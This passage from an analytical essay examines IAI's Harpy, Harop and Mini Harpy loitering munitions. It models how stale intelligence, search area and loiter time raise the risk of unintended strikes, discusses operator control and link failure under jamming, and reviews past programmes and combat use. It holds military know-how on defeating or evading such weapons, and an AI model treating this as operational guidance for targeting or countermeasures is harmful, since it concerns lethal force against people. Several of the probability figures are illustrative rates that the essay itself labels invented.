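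A passive seeker can't distinguish a radar that has left from one that is switched off, so a radar crew that stays silent could cause the weapon to move on to a less important secondary target. Planners would have chosen that type of target before launch, but the weapon would attack it near the end of the mission, when their information is oldest.

### How intelligence ages

Air forces had to plan with out-of-date information long before the Harpy NG. *Unmanned Tactical Air Vehicles* (1997), a paper by two researchers at Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, warned that reports on mobile air-defence units are "likely to be stale" by the time a mission launches. The researchers wanted aircraft that could find these units during the mission. A radar-seeking loitering munition finds hostile radars that transmit, but it doesn't update the planner's information about anyone else.

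If the newest photograph of an area is 12 hours old at launch, the flight out takes two hours and the search lasts seven, the information is 21 hours old when the search ends. A photograph taken in the last hour before launch would be at most ten hours old by then. Getting new intelligence just before launch can therefore reduce the age of the information more than shortening the search by an hour or two, though a planner can do both.

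How much this matters depends on how long units stay in place. If units leave their positions at random, after six hours on average, the chance that a particular unit is still there after t hours is e^(−t/6), which is 72% after two hours, 19% after ten and 3% after 21. The six-hour average is invented, and real units don't move at random. An air-defence crew may move as soon as it has fired, while a field hospital may stay for weeks.

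Civilians may also move in after the photograph is taken. A family may shelter in a farmhouse beside a field that has no radar in the morning, and an air-defence crew may drive one into it that afternoon. The planner would have had no reason to mark the farmhouse or the field, and the abort rule wouldn't protect the family.

The political situation can also change during a flight. If a ceasefire begins at 18:00, a Harpy launched at noon with fuel until 21:00 may have no link to receive an order to stop. A commander who expects the ceasefire can set an earlier end time. Otherwise, the weapon could attack if the other side's crews turn on their radars during the remaining three hours.

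### Combining area and time

A larger area and a longer search both increase the chance that the weapon meets an emitter that nobody planned for. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts argue that as weapons operate over larger areas and for longer, it becomes harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. They urge states to control both area and duration. A standard probability formula shows how the two limits combine.

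Let λ be the average rate at which unplanned matching emitters start transmitting, per unit of area and per hour. "Unplanned" means that the planner didn't know about the emitter or wouldn't have wanted to attack it, and "matching" means that its signal fits the library. Let A be the area in which the weapon can detect and strike emitters, and T the length of the search. The average number of such emitters is then λAT. If they appear independently of one another and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

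1 − exp(−λAT).

This follows from dividing the search into n small pieces of area and time. Each piece has a chance of about λAT/n of containing an unplanned emitter, so the chance that none does is (1 − λAT/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−λAT).

If λ is 0.05 per 1,000 km² per hour, an area of 1,000 km² has one unplanned emitter every 20 hours on average. This rate is invented, and no air force seems to have published a real one.

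| Area | Search time | Average number of unplanned emitters (λAT) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km² | 2 hours | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2,000 km² | 2 hours | 0.20 | 18% |
| 500 km² | 9 hours | 0.225 | 20% |
| 2,000 km² | 9 hours | 0.90 | 59% |

The chance of meeting an unplanned emitter depends on area and time only through their product, so halving either has the same effect. The largest mission in the table has 18 times the exposure of the smallest, whatever the true rate λ. But the percentages depend heavily on λ. If it were a tenth as high, the largest mission would have a 9% chance of meeting an unplanned emitter.

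The planner also has to use the right area. In the earlier example, the weapon flies over 314 km² but can detect radars across 2,830 km². For a two-hour search at the same rate, the chance is 3% using the smaller area and 25% using the larger one. The 25% figure is correct if the weapon has no strike boundary.

The formula counts emitters that start transmitting during the search but not those already transmitting when it begins, which planners need to find in advance. It assumes that the seeker can detect emitters anywhere in the area throughout the search, but a real weapon may be too far away when a radar transmits briefly. It also ignores that emitters cluster around ports and airfields, and that an air raid can prompt many crews to switch on together. Nor does it account for ships, which usually arrive with their radars already transmitting. Doubling the radius of an area roughly doubles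 the number of ships that cross its edge in an hour, but it quadruples the ground on which new radars can switch on.

Meeting an unplanned emitter doesn't necessarily mean attacking it, since the weapon may already have found a target and destroyed itself in the attack. Let μ be the rate at which intended targets appear, measured in the same way as λ. If the weapon attacks the first match of either kind, the chance that it attacks an unplanned emitter is

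λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)AT)).

If intended targets appear four times as often as unplanned ones, the chance of attacking an unplanned target on the largest mission falls from 59% to 20%. If the enemy's crews do not transmit, μ is zero and the chance returns to 59%. The weapon is therefore most likely to attack the wrong radar when the threat of attack has kept the intended ones from transmitting.

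### What tighter limits cost the attacker

A radar survives if its crew keeps it from transmitting until the weapon's deadline passes. The British researchers warn that anti-radiation missiles have the same weakness. A Harpy forces the crew to wait longer, but still only for a limited time. Since makers advertise endurance, a crew that spots a launch can estimate the latest time the weapon could still be overhead. An attacker can hide the real deadline by launching at irregular intervals.

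How much the attacker loses by limiting the search time depends on the purpose of the mission. If the Harpys are protecting a 40-minute air raid, an hour's search may be enough, even if every hostile radar survives by staying silent. Destroying the radars is harder, because their crews decide when to transmit. A longer search makes it more likely that a crew will transmit, either by mistake or because an attack makes staying silent the greater danger.

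An attacker can cover a long period with several short missions, but this costs more. Covering nine hours takes five weapons that can each loiter for two hours. If none finds a target, the attacker spends about $2.5 million at the price South Korea paid in 1997, instead of $500,000 for one weapon that can loiter for all nine hours. The Mini Harpy's design imposes a similar limit, since IAI lists its endurance as one hour.

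Splitting the mission among several weapons reduces the risk only if planners check the area again before each launch. At the invented rate, ten hours over 500 km² gives a 22% chance of meeting an unplanned emitter, whether one weapon flies for ten hours or five fly for two hours each. If planners find that a friendly unit has moved in, they can redraw the area or cancel the next launch. Launching all five based on the same twelve-hour-old photograph costs five times as much as launching one and carries the same risk.

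A smaller area may also exclude the target. A circle of 500 km² has a radius of about 12.6 km, while many air-defence missiles can reach 40 km or more, so a battery well outside the circle could still fire at aircraft above its centre. To suppress that battery, the planner has to extend the area to cover the ground where it might be, which may include towns and roads that nobody has checked recently. Drawing several small areas around the most likely positions would leave out some of that ground, but it requires the kind of intelligence about the target's location that IAI says its customers don't need.

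## Adding a camera and an operator

When planners extend a search area to reach a distant missile battery, they may include towns that nobody has checked recently. A camera and a radio link let a person check the ground around a target just before the attack. IAI designed the Harop to work this way. The standard version has no radio seeker and therefore lacks the emitter library that restricts the Harpy to certain radars, so its operator can attack anything visible on the video.

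### How an operator attacks with a Harop

The Harop flies to a preset "holding area" on its own and waits there, according to an IAI product page that Watts and Bode quote. An operator then sends one of the waiting weapons to the target area and selects a target on the video. The Harop tracks that target by itself, dives, and explodes on impact.

The operator also decides when to attack. When IAI announced a naval version in 2017, it said operators can abort an attack "to avoid collateral damage", and Levy said they can choose its precise timing. If a bus stops beside the target, the operator can wait for it to leave, or break off the dive and try again later. IAI advertises "re-attack" only for the Mini Harpy, but a Harop with fuel left could presumably re-attack too. An operator can also compare the video with a map, and call the weapon off if a ceasefire begins during its flight.

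All of this depends on the radio link. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) gives the link a range of about 200 km. IAI has published the same range for the Harop, so the link probably explains why a weapon with nine hours of fuel has such a short range. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* instead reports a satellite link, which would remove that limit. Customers may have bought different links.

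The curve of the Earth can block a direct link from a ground station during the dive. At 200 km from the station, a Harop drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 2,400 m. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives its top speed as 416 km/h. In a near-vertical dive at that speed, it would fall the last 2,400 m in about 21 seconds, during which nobody could abort the attack. At 100 km from the station, it would lose the link at about 590 m, five seconds before impact. The weapon can still hit its target without the link, because it does its own tracking. A relay aircraft or a satellite would maintain the link through the dive.

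Barrie and colleagues also list passive radar homing among the Harop's sensors, but The Aviationist and IAI both say the camera replaced the radio seeker. Later lists that include radar homing may have copied the plan for a Harpy with both sensors, which Flight International reported around 2000. StrategyPage's *SEAD For The Frugal And Demanding* (2019) describes the Harop as able to operate autonomously "like many UAVs". The comparison suggests that "autonomously" refers to flight, since most uncrewed aircraft don't choose their own targets.

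### What the operator can and cannot see

An operator watching video may notice things near the antenna that the radar's signal doesn't reveal, such as an apartment block, a line of cars, or a crew walking out with raised hands. The operator may also recognise that the "radar" on a school roof is only a small decoy transmitter, or that an earlier strike has already wrecked the target. A camera can also find a radar or missile launcher that isn't transmitting.

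A camera can't show a wide area and fine detail at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the image is 1,920 pixels wide and the weapon is 5 km from a radar truck. If the operator zooms in on the truck with a view two degrees wide, the image covers 175 m of ground and each pixel about 9 cm. A person half a metre across fills five or six pixels, but the operator may miss a family 100 m from the truck because they are outside the image. A 30-degree view covers 2.7 km, but each pixel covers 1.4 m, so the operator may not see the family even if they are beside the truck.

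Searching with the narrow view is also slow. The Harpy NG, which shares the Harop's airframe, reportedly averages 120 km/h. At that speed, a view 175 m wide covers about 21 km² an hour, so searching a circle with a radius of 10 km would take 15 hours, longer than the Harop can fly. The wide view covers the same circle in about an hour. *Loitering Munitions – Battlefield Game Changer*, an IAI-sponsored article on the site Naval News, compares searching with a camera alone to looking "through a straw". IAI says the Harop's camera has 360-degree coverage, presumably meaning that it can turn in any direction, since it can't show every direction in detail at once.

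Neither an ordinary nor an infrared camera can show who is behind a wall, and thick cloud hides the ground from both. IAI claims in a sponsored article that the Harop can fly below the cloud base, but it's easier to see and shoot down there. If both armies use the same type of vehicle, the operator needs visible markings or information from elsewhere to tell whose it is. The video also reaches the operator late. If the video and the operator's command together take one second to travel (another invented figure), a Harop diving at 416 km/h covers 116 m in that time.

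### Why IAI added the camera

The military reason for adding a camera is that the Harpy can't attack a radar that stays switched off. In 1999 IAI and Raytheon, the maker of the HARM, presented Cutlass, a weapon meant to solve this. According to Defense Update's *Hunter Killer Drone Target Ballistic Missile Launchers*, Cutlass combined the Harpy's airframe with Raytheon's sensors and was to attack silent air-defence weapons and ballistic-missile launchers. With other seekers, it could also hunt vehicles or be used in urban combat.

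Cutlass needed an operator because its targets were harder to identify. A signal that matches a narrow library entry provides a good deal of information about the radar that sent it, but a missile launcher under a net can look much like a fuel truck. Cutlass was meant to send information about a possible target to an operator, who would confirm the identification and permit the attack. The direct link was to reach 150 km, and each weapon could relay signals for others. If no hop could exceed 150 km, controlling a weapon 600 km away would require three others as relays, and losing one could break the chain. These were design aims in a proposal, and no published test shows that they worked.

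According to IAI's sponsored article, carrying a camera instead of a radio seeker made the Harop, the Harpy's successor, "a multi-purpose strike weapon". On its product page, IAI lists unmanned surface vessels, command posts, supply depots and tanks as targets, as well as air defences.

What buyers have made public also suggests that they wanted firepower. Estonia ordered long-range loitering munitions from IAI in 2023 for more than €100 million. Fiorenza (2023) reports in Janes that the buyer and IAI jointly said the weapons would significantly increase Estonia's "indirect fire capabilities", meaning its ability to hit targets its gunners can't see directly. The quoted statement didn't name the model, but IAI sent out photographs of the Harop and the Mini Harpy. Airforce Technology reports that Germany's defence ministry had earlier funded the Harop's development to its own requirements.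 Watts and Bode record that the German project paired the Harop with a separate surveillance drone, in a system whose name referred to attacks on "individual and point targets".

IAI's current brochure also advertises control, listing "man-in-the-loop attack, avoiding collateral damage" among the Harop's highlights. But IAI removed the radio seeker, although it could have kept the seeker and used the camera to check each radar before an attack. This suggests that control wasn't the main aim. Weight or cost may have forced a choice between the two sensors, but IAI still chose the one that allowed more kinds of target. The operator was probably both a selling point and a necessity, since software of that period couldn't reliably recognise such varied targets in a picture.

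### Mini Harpy's two sensors and two modes

IAI's Mini Harpy combines a radio seeker and a camera. The seeker listens in all directions and, when it finds a match, turns the camera towards the source. Watts and Bode describe how the operator can then inspect the target and approve the attack. This largely removes the need to search with the camera's narrow field of view. If the seeker's direction is accurate to one degree, the source will appear in a two-degree view.

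Two sensors are also harder to fool than one. A transmitter on a roof can imitate a radar's signal and an inflatable model can imitate its shape, but a decoy must do both to fool the Mini Harpy. Switching the radar off may no longer protect it, because once the operator has found the radar truck on video, the attack can continue without a signal. IAI hasn't described this part of the attack in detail.

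The Mini Harpy can also attack without an operator's approval. IAI's product page lists "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". According to The Aviationist, the weapon can select targets by itself when it uses the radio seeker against emitters, but needs an operator when it uses the camera against anything else. If so, the autonomous mode is limited to the same class of targets as the Harpy.

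IAI's later advertising does not make this distinction. In a brochure dated September 2025, IAI says that the Mini Harpy can automatically search for and engage targets "of all types", moving or stationary. The brochure also mentions "emitting and non-emitting targets", so "all types" presumably includes objects that only the camera can detect. It also lists "'Man in the Loop' to avoid collateral damage".

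The two statements are compatible if software finds and tracks the target and a person then approves the attack. IAI may mean only that, or it may mean that the weapon can recognise a vehicle on camera and attack it without approval, which would go well beyond what the Harpy does. The company hasn't said which, nor has it published error rates or a list of the objects the software can recognise. Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025), a report from a Washington arms show in October 2025, describes the weapon as having man-in-the-loop control.

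### What a wider target class does to the error rate

The Harpy's target class is narrow partly because few civilians own anything that sends out a signal like a missile battery's. Many civilians own vehicles, however, and image-recognition software can mistake these for tanks. Suppose an area contains 20 enemy tanks and 2,000 other vehicles, and the software matches 95% of the tanks and 2% of the other vehicles. These are the invented rates from the earlier radar example, where 71% of the matches were correct. Here the software produces 19 correct matches and 40 wrong ones, so only 32% are correct.

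An operator can reject many of the wrong matches. The table shows how much the results depend on the share of wrong matches rejected, assuming the operator approves 95% of the correct ones.

| Who checks the matches | Right matches left | Wrong matches left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 | 40 | 32% |
| An operator who rejects half of the wrong ones | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| An operator who rejects 90% of the wrong ones | 18 | 4 | 82% |

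An operator needs a clear picture and enough time to reject 90%. One who controls several weapons or has come to trust the software may approve a match after a glance, and get results little better than those in the second row.

No sensor can define some of the Harop's advertised target classes, because a warehouse becomes a supply depot, or a house a command post, through what people do inside. The operator may know this from an intelligence report, but the picture alone won't show it. Yet in *Loitering Munitions – Battlefield Game Changer*, IAI describes the Harop's method as "shoot first and then seek a target", with no preliminary intelligence. That may be enough to find a tank in open country, but to attack a command post lawfully and sensibly, somebody needs to know what the building is for.

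### When the link fails

If the link is lost, the operator can no longer approve or abort an attack, so the weapon has to follow a rule set in advance. The table lists four possible rules, and the last two turn an operator-approved weapon into an autonomous one.

| Rule when the link fails | Effect of the enemy's jamming | Who has decided what the weapon hits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep circling without attacking until the link returns or the fuel runs out | The weapon is useless while the jamming lasts | Nobody, because there is no attack |
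| Complete an attack that the operator has already approved | The operator can't abort | The operator, using a picture that may be out of date |
| Attack any radar that matches the emitter library | Radars that transmit are still at risk | The planners, before launch |
| Attack any object that software recognises on camera | Silent targets are still at risk too | The planners, before launch, through the recognition software |

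IAI hasn't published the rule for either weapon. Because the Harop flies on its own but needs an operator to select a target, the first rule seems most likely before an attack. Once the dive has begun, the second rule seems more likely, because a Harop far from its ground station may lose the link in every dive, even without jamming. If SIPRI is right that the Harop also has an autonomous mode for air defences, the third rule is possible too. The Mini Harpy has the sensors for any of the four rules. It isn't public whether its operator can change modes in flight, or whether losing the link can trigger the change.

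IAI's Harop brochure says the weapon "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". This treats navigation and communication as one problem. A weapon that resists satellite-navigation jamming can still determine its position, but its operator may be unable to communicate with it. The sponsored article claims that Harops were used successfully in combat under electronic countermeasures that kept other loitering munitions on the ground. It doesn't specify whether those countermeasures affected the control link.

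Jamming may also affect one direction of the link more than the other. Suppose the weapon is 200 km from its control station and 10 km from an enemy jammer. If the station and the jammer transmit with equal power and similar antennas, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong when it reaches the weapon, because strength falls with the square of distance. The Harop's makers can reduce this disadvantage with antennas that favour the station's direction and signals that hop between frequencies. The jammer is less likely to disrupt the video, which is received at the station, 200 km from the jammer and probably below its horizon. An operator could therefore see a bus pull up beside the target but be unable to get an abort order through to the weapon.

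Each rule has a drawback. If the weapon stops attacking, an enemy can protect a whole region with a jammer, although a weapon with a suitable radio seeker may home in on the jammer's signal. If the weapon switches to autonomous mode, an enemy can use jamming to make it attack without a person's approval. This would happen over the most heavily defended ground, where the commander may have counted on an operator to check for civilians. Planners who allow this switch should set the search area, loiter time and target class as tightly as they would for a Harpy.

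### Long-range drones with radar seekers

A radio seeker is most useful where a control link is hardest to maintain. A drone can reach an oil terminal 1,000 km away using only stored coordinates, because the terminal doesn't move, but a truck-mounted radar may have moved by the time the drone arrives. An operator would need a satellite link or a chain of relays to find the radar with a camera, whereas a drone with a radio seeker can find it without an operator if the radar transmits.

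Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, with its radio seeker and reported range of 1,000 km, fits this description. According to Watts and Bode, the state agency NCSIST planned to build 104 of them in the six years after production began in late 2019. The agency's publicity shows the weapon attacking what appears to be a Chinese aircraft-carrier group. NCSIST is reportedly also working on a decoy version. If the decoys led ships or missile batteries to switch on their radars, the armed version would have more signals to home on.

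US Special Operations Command has also requested a loitering drone that can attack emitters autonomously. Jammers are an obvious target for such a drone because they cut the link to weapons that depend on an operator. But a jammer can be as small as a box on a car roof, and it may transmit on frequencies that mobile phones and civilian drones also use. A library that covers such jammers will be harder to keep free of civilian signals than one that contains only fire-control radars.

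## What testing, purchases and combat show

In the 1980s, before US Special Operations Command requested its drone, the US armed forces developed two similar radar-seeking loitering munitions, Seek Spinner and Tacit Rainbow, and West Germany developed the Drohne Anti-Radar (DAR). None of them entered service. Tacit Rainbow is still worth studying because government auditors published their findings on it, and no government appears to have published anything similar about the Harpy.

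### Two American programmes

Seek Spinner was a simple, slow drone that Boeing powered with a modified snowmobile engine and programmed to fly to a chosen area and circle there until it detected a radar. *Boeing CQM/CGM-121 Pave Tiger/Seek Spinner*, an online history, traces the design to Pave Tiger, an earlier Boeing drone. Boeing built 14 Pave Tigers before that programme ended in 1984, and Congress made the Pentagon restart the work in 1987. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing YCGM-121B Seek Spinner*, testing had "promising results", but the programme ended after a last flight in late 1989 because of its cost and the alternatives available.

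The main alternative was Tacit Rainbow, which the Pentagon cancelled a year later. Northrop designed it as a small jet-powered missile that bombers and fighters would launch ahead of a raid. It could supposedly stay in the air for 80 minutes. The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow* reprints the Air Force's 1987 description, which would fit the Harpy almost word for word, including the return to loitering if a radar switches off.

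According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989), an Air Force B-52 launched a Tacit Rainbow missile over a California test range on 17 May 1989, and the missile homed in on its target even though the radar switched off once during the flight. This is the closest thing in the public record to a test of the abort rule that IAI advertises for the Harpy. The account comes from Air Force officials, though, and the radar may have switched off long before the dive, when the missile had plenty of time to wait for the signal to return.

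The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, found the missile unreliable in testing, according to the summary of its *Electronic Warfare* (1991). The National Interest, quoting the full report, says the missile missed its target in more than half of 16 test flights because of guidance failures and other faults, and that only two of the last ten flights succeeded. "More than half" suggests nine or ten misses, in which case the first six flights went much better than the last ten, perhaps because the later tests were harder.

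Ten flights are too few to measure reliability precisely, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The figures also cover only hits on the intended radar, not how often the missile would have attacked some other emitter, which matters more for judging whether its target class could limit what it attacks.

Poor reliability added to the cost of hitting a target. In the Los Angeles Times' *Paisley Halted Experts’ Attempt to Kill Missile* (1988), Navy sources say the cost of each missile had risen from $30,000 to $300,000. If one missile in five succeeds, a commander needs 11 for a 90% chance of at least one hit, at a cost of $3.3 million at the higher price. If the success rate were 80%, a figure chosen for illustration, two missiles would be enough, and they would cost $60,000 at the original price.

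### Was the seeker to blame?

Sources disagree about how much of the trouble came from the seeker. *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow*, another online history, attributes the cost overruns mainly to the seeker's software. The Navy officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times mentioned technical difficulties with the seeker, but they also said the airframe turned badly because Northrop had adapted it from a general-purpose drone.

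The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) was more positive about the seeker, reporting that its software had passed qualification and reliability testing. These accounts can all be true, because software can be late and expensive and still pass its tests, and a guidance failure may start in the navigation system or the controls. The Inspector General also found that the missile's specification did not satisfy the military's stated requirement, so software could meet the specification and still fall short of what the services needed.

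Northrop also had trouble with the software for programming the missile before launch. The software was a year late and $1 million over budget, and the Air Force decided to seek competing bids to finish it. A B-52 crew would have used it to tell the missile where to go and what to attack. Because people could control the missile only before launch, the limits on a mission depended on this software, and the missile could be unready even if its seeker worked.

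### Why Tacit Rainbow ended

The Inspector General blamed the programme's management. The Air Force started full-scale development in 1981 without clearly defining what the missile had to do, and a joint requirement followed only in 1985. Nobody had prepared an independent cost estimate or a study of whether the missile was worth its cost. The Air Force was working on its first such study in 1990, nine years late. The programme was so secret that it did not go through the Pentagon's usual reviews until 1986.

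Northrop was supposed to finish development by July 1983 at a target cost of $110.9 million. In December 1989 it expected to exceed a revised limit of $372.2 million by $100 million, bringing the total to more than four times the original target. In 1985, scientists at the Navy's China Lake weapons laboratory had recommended ending Northrop's contract. According to the Los Angeles Times, an assistant Navy secretary, Melvyn Paisley, overruled them. Some of the newspaper's sources had a grievance, since the laboratory's technical director lost his job after the dispute and other staff had to move to new posts.

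Other missiles survived overruns, so overruns alone don't explain the cancellation. GAO's *Tactical Missile Acquisitions* (1991) examined 12 American missile systems that had been in production for at least five years, including the HARM, and found that all 12 had exceeded their planned costs and schedules. The Air Force kept another missile, the air-to-air AMRAAM, even though its estimated cost had risen from $3.4 billion to $13.1 billion.

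Tacit Rainbow had less support. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisition Programs* (1989), the Air Force withdrew from the ground-launched version in December 1988 and the Navy withdrew from the air-launched version the following April, both to save money. The missile was meant to supplement aircraft that already attacked or jammed radars and would not have replaced any existing missile, so buying it would have added to the budget without savings elsewhere. The defence secretary cancelled it in December 1990. GAO counted $84 million in uncommitted production money at that point and suggested that Congress take back whatever the shutdown didn't need.

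### The German DAR and the Harpy's American trial

Dornier's DAR resembled the Harpy more closely than Tacit Rainbow did. It was a propeller-driven delta-wing drone that weighed 110 kg, flew for up to three hours, and compared radar signals with a catalogue of targets loaded before launch. One truck carried 18 drones, the same number as a Harpy truck. Dornier never developed a workable seeker, and with the Soviet threat gone, Germany ended the project in 1994.

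Israel can't have developed the original Harpy from design documents that Germany sold it in or after 1994, when the German project ended, although some accounts say it did. GAO reports that the US defence secretary ordered an evaluation of the Harpy in 1988, so the weapon already existed in some form by then. The dates don't rule out the sale itself, and IAI may have used German work in later versions. Engineers in the two countries may also have exchanged ideas earlier.

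The American evaluation of the Harpy is the earliest known sign of outside interest in the weapon. GAO describes the Harpy as similar to Seek Spinner in design and intended use. Air Force and Army officials told GAO that neither weapon met their requirements, because aircraft couldn't launch them and they didn't fit the Army's rocket launcher. The objection did not concern how the Harpy selects a target. GAO gives no test results from the evaluation, so its account doesn't show how well the seeker works.

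### Why so few states built such weapons

In CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Scharre asks why armed forces don't have more autonomous weapons if such weapons are so valuable. Many countries build systems that automatically protect vehicles against rockets, yet the Harpy was his only example of a weapon that searches a wide area and attacks on its own. He found this puzzling because people often assume that states will readily use simple autonomous weapons where there is little else to hit.

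The failed programmes suggest that the technology was harder than it looked. Receivers that detect radars are old, but Dornier couldn't build a suitable one for a small drone, and Tacit Rainbow's guidance was still failing after nine years. But difficulty can't fully explain the failures, because Israel produced a weapon that foreign customers bought, and Seek Spinner reportedly did well in its tests.

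Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Horizon* reports that critics accused the US Air Force of resisting weapons that could replace its pilots, and that its leaders denied this, citing Tacit Rainbow and Seek Spinner. The magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* describes a history by Thomas Ehrhard that also rejects the accusation. Ehrhard was a special assistant to the Air Force's chief of staff, so he was not a neutral judge. But the Air Force's decision to stay with Tacit Rainbow after the Navy had left also counts against the accusation.

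A lack of urgent need explains more. The United States already had the HARM and crews who specialised in hunting radars. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an attack on its dense air defences became unlikely, and spending on a second way to attack radars was hard to justify. This explanation fits Israel less well, because Israel also had anti-radiation missiles and a strong air force. But Israel had fought Soviet-built air defences in 1973 and 1982 and expected to meet them again.

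Of the possible explanations, unease about losing control of the weapon would matter most to the debate about autonomy, but the American audits contain no evidence for it. Their objections to Tacit Rainbow concern money, requirements, testing and production. Such unease may still have affected decisions at a lower level, though McGrath, the retired naval officer, doubted the TASM for mostly practical reasons.

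### Buyers and copies

Scharre's puzzle concerns makers more than users. By 2014 Israel had sold the Harpy to several countries, including South Korea, China, India and Turkey, so air forces with quite different enemies considered it worth buying. The sales don't show how well it works, because buyers may have seen secret test results or simply trusted the seller, and few publish their reasons.

More makers have appeared since. In 2017 China showed the ASN-301, a radar-seeking drone that looks much like the Harpys it had bought in the 1990s. Taiwan showed the Chien Hsiang in the same year. Both countries face an opponent with modern air defences, which fits the explanation that countries acquire these weapons because they need them. The similar airframes are little evidence of what the seekers inside are like, and neither country has published an error rate.

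North Korea's version is probably not a radar-seeking weapon. In August 2024 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un watching a test of attack drones, one of which closely resembled the Harop, an Israeli weapon that uses a camera. The drones hit ground targets, including a mock tank, which a radio seeker couldn't have found. North Korea appears to have copied the Harop's shape, but photographs can't show whether an operator controlled the North Korean drone.

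The United States may be returning to a weapon it turned down. A June 2026 deal between companies provides for making the Harpy and Harop for the American market, almost four decades after the defence secretary ordered the first evaluation. The deal doesn't show that any armed service has bought either weapon or accepted the Harpy's autonomous mode. If the Pentagon buys the Harpy, American testers may eventually produce the kind of public record that the weapon lacks.

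### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016 and 2020

Most of what outsiders know about these weapons in combat concerns the Harop, which an operator controls by camera. Azerbaijan used it in April 2016 during several days of fighting with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, then under Armenian control. Outside analysts recognised a Harop in video from the area. The numbers launched and lost aren't public.

A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said a Harop had struck a bus carrying volunteers to the fighting and killed seven of them. No independent investigation of the strike appears to be public, so Armenia is the only source for the number of dead, the type of weapon and the reason for the attack.

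Even if the claim is correct, it is not evidence about the radio seeker, which the Harop lacks. Somebody must have selected the bus, or something close to it, on video. The operator may have known that the passengers were on their way to fight, or may have mistaken them for soldiers already in the field. Either way, a person would have made the decision from a picture, so the attack would not help anyone estimate how often a Harpy attacks the wrong radar.

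The Harop played a larger part in the six-week war of autumn 2020. Azerbaijan and Armenia agreed that Azerbaijan was using Israeli weapons. An adviser to Azerbaijan's president publicly praised Israeli attack drones early in the war, and Armenia recalled its ambassador from Israel in protest at the arms sales. Azerbaijan also had other loitering munitions, including the Israeli SkyStriker and Orbiter 1K, which both use cameras.

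Azerbaijan published many videos of attacks on air-defence vehicles, including parts of the long-range S-300 system. Independent analysts who counted wrecks in photographs and video confirmed that Armenian forces had lost many such vehicles, but often couldn't confirm which weapon had destroyed each one. Turkish-built Bayraktar TB2 drones, which fire small guided missiles and then fly home, filmed many of the strikes. Artillery destroyed other targets after drones had found them, so the Harop did not cause all the damage to Armenia's air defences.

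Azerbaijan also sent old An-2 biplanes without crews over Armenian positions, apparently to draw fire. This tactic would have suited a radar-seeking weapon well, but it doesn't prove that Azerbaijan had one in the air, because an operator watching from a TB2 can also see a missile launch and attack the launcher.

Armenia claimed to have shot down large numbers of Azerbaijani drones, and Azerbaijan acknowledged far fewer losses. A loitering munition destroys itself in a successful attack, so wreckage alone doesn't show how many were shot down. Human rights groups documented civilian deaths on both sides, mostly from rockets, missiles and artillery. These findings don't rule out civilian deaths from the Harop, since investigators can identify a rocket lodged in a street more easily than the fragments of a small drone.

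### Syria and Libya

In May 2018, Israel published video of a strike on a Syrian Pantsir, a truck that carries air-defence missiles, guns and radars. The footage came from a camera in the weapon's nose. Some analysts identified the weapon as a Harop, while others suggested a different Israeli missile. The truck was stationary, with some of its crew outside, and may not have been transmitting. The video shows that a camera-guided weapon can destroy an air-defence vehicle that a radio seeker might not have found.

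The best-known claim that a loitering munition attacked people autonomously comes from Libya and involves a weapon that doesn't seek radars. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a camera, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It didn't establish that a particular Kargu-2 had selected and killed someone in that mode, and the manufacturer has said that an operator must order each attack. The case concerns image-recognition software, so better evidence about it still wouldn't answer questions about emitter libraries.

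### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is more relevant, because India owns both the Harpy and the Harop and said it had attacked radars. On 8 May its government announced strikes on air-defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan, and said it had reliably learned of the "neutralisation" of an air-defence system at Lahore. It didn't name the weapons in the announcement.

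Pakistan's military said that India had used Harops. Its spokesman first said that the military had brought down 12 drones, then 25, and by the next day Pakistani officials had raised the total to 77. He said that the military had used both gunfire and electronic means. Photographs of wreckage support the claim that India used Harops, but nobody outside Pakistan has verified the totals, which may include other types of drone. People on the ground can also mistake a Harop that hit the ground without finding a target for one that air defences shot down.

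Both governments reported a hit on a military target near Lahore. Pakistan said that one drone had wounded four soldiers and partly damaged equipment at a military site, while India said that its attack had put an air-defence system out of action. The hit is therefore fairly certain, but the extent of the damage is unclear.

Pakistan also reported a civilian death in the southern province of Sindh. It isn't clear whether the person was near an intended target or under a drone that air defences had hit. A drone brought down over a village still carries its warhead, so a successful defence can also kill people on the ground.

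Pakistan's defence minister told parliament that the drones were sent to locate the country's air defences, and that Pakistani forces had held back from intercepting them to avoid revealing their positions. This is hard to reconcile with the military's claims, though both could be true at different times or places. If he was right, the drones partly suppressed the air defences without destroying anything.

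Some Indian press reports, citing unnamed sources, said that India used the Harpy at Lahore. If true, this would be the most important combat case on record, because the Harpy would have attacked on a signal match alone. No official has publicly confirmed it. Journalists often confuse the Harpy with the Harop, and the wreckage that analysts identified came from Harops. India may have used both.

### Has anyone used the autonomous mode?

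IAI advertises the Harpy's success in combat, but doesn't name a war, a customer or a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether such weapons had been used in autonomous mode. Fighting since then has produced no public evidence that settles this.

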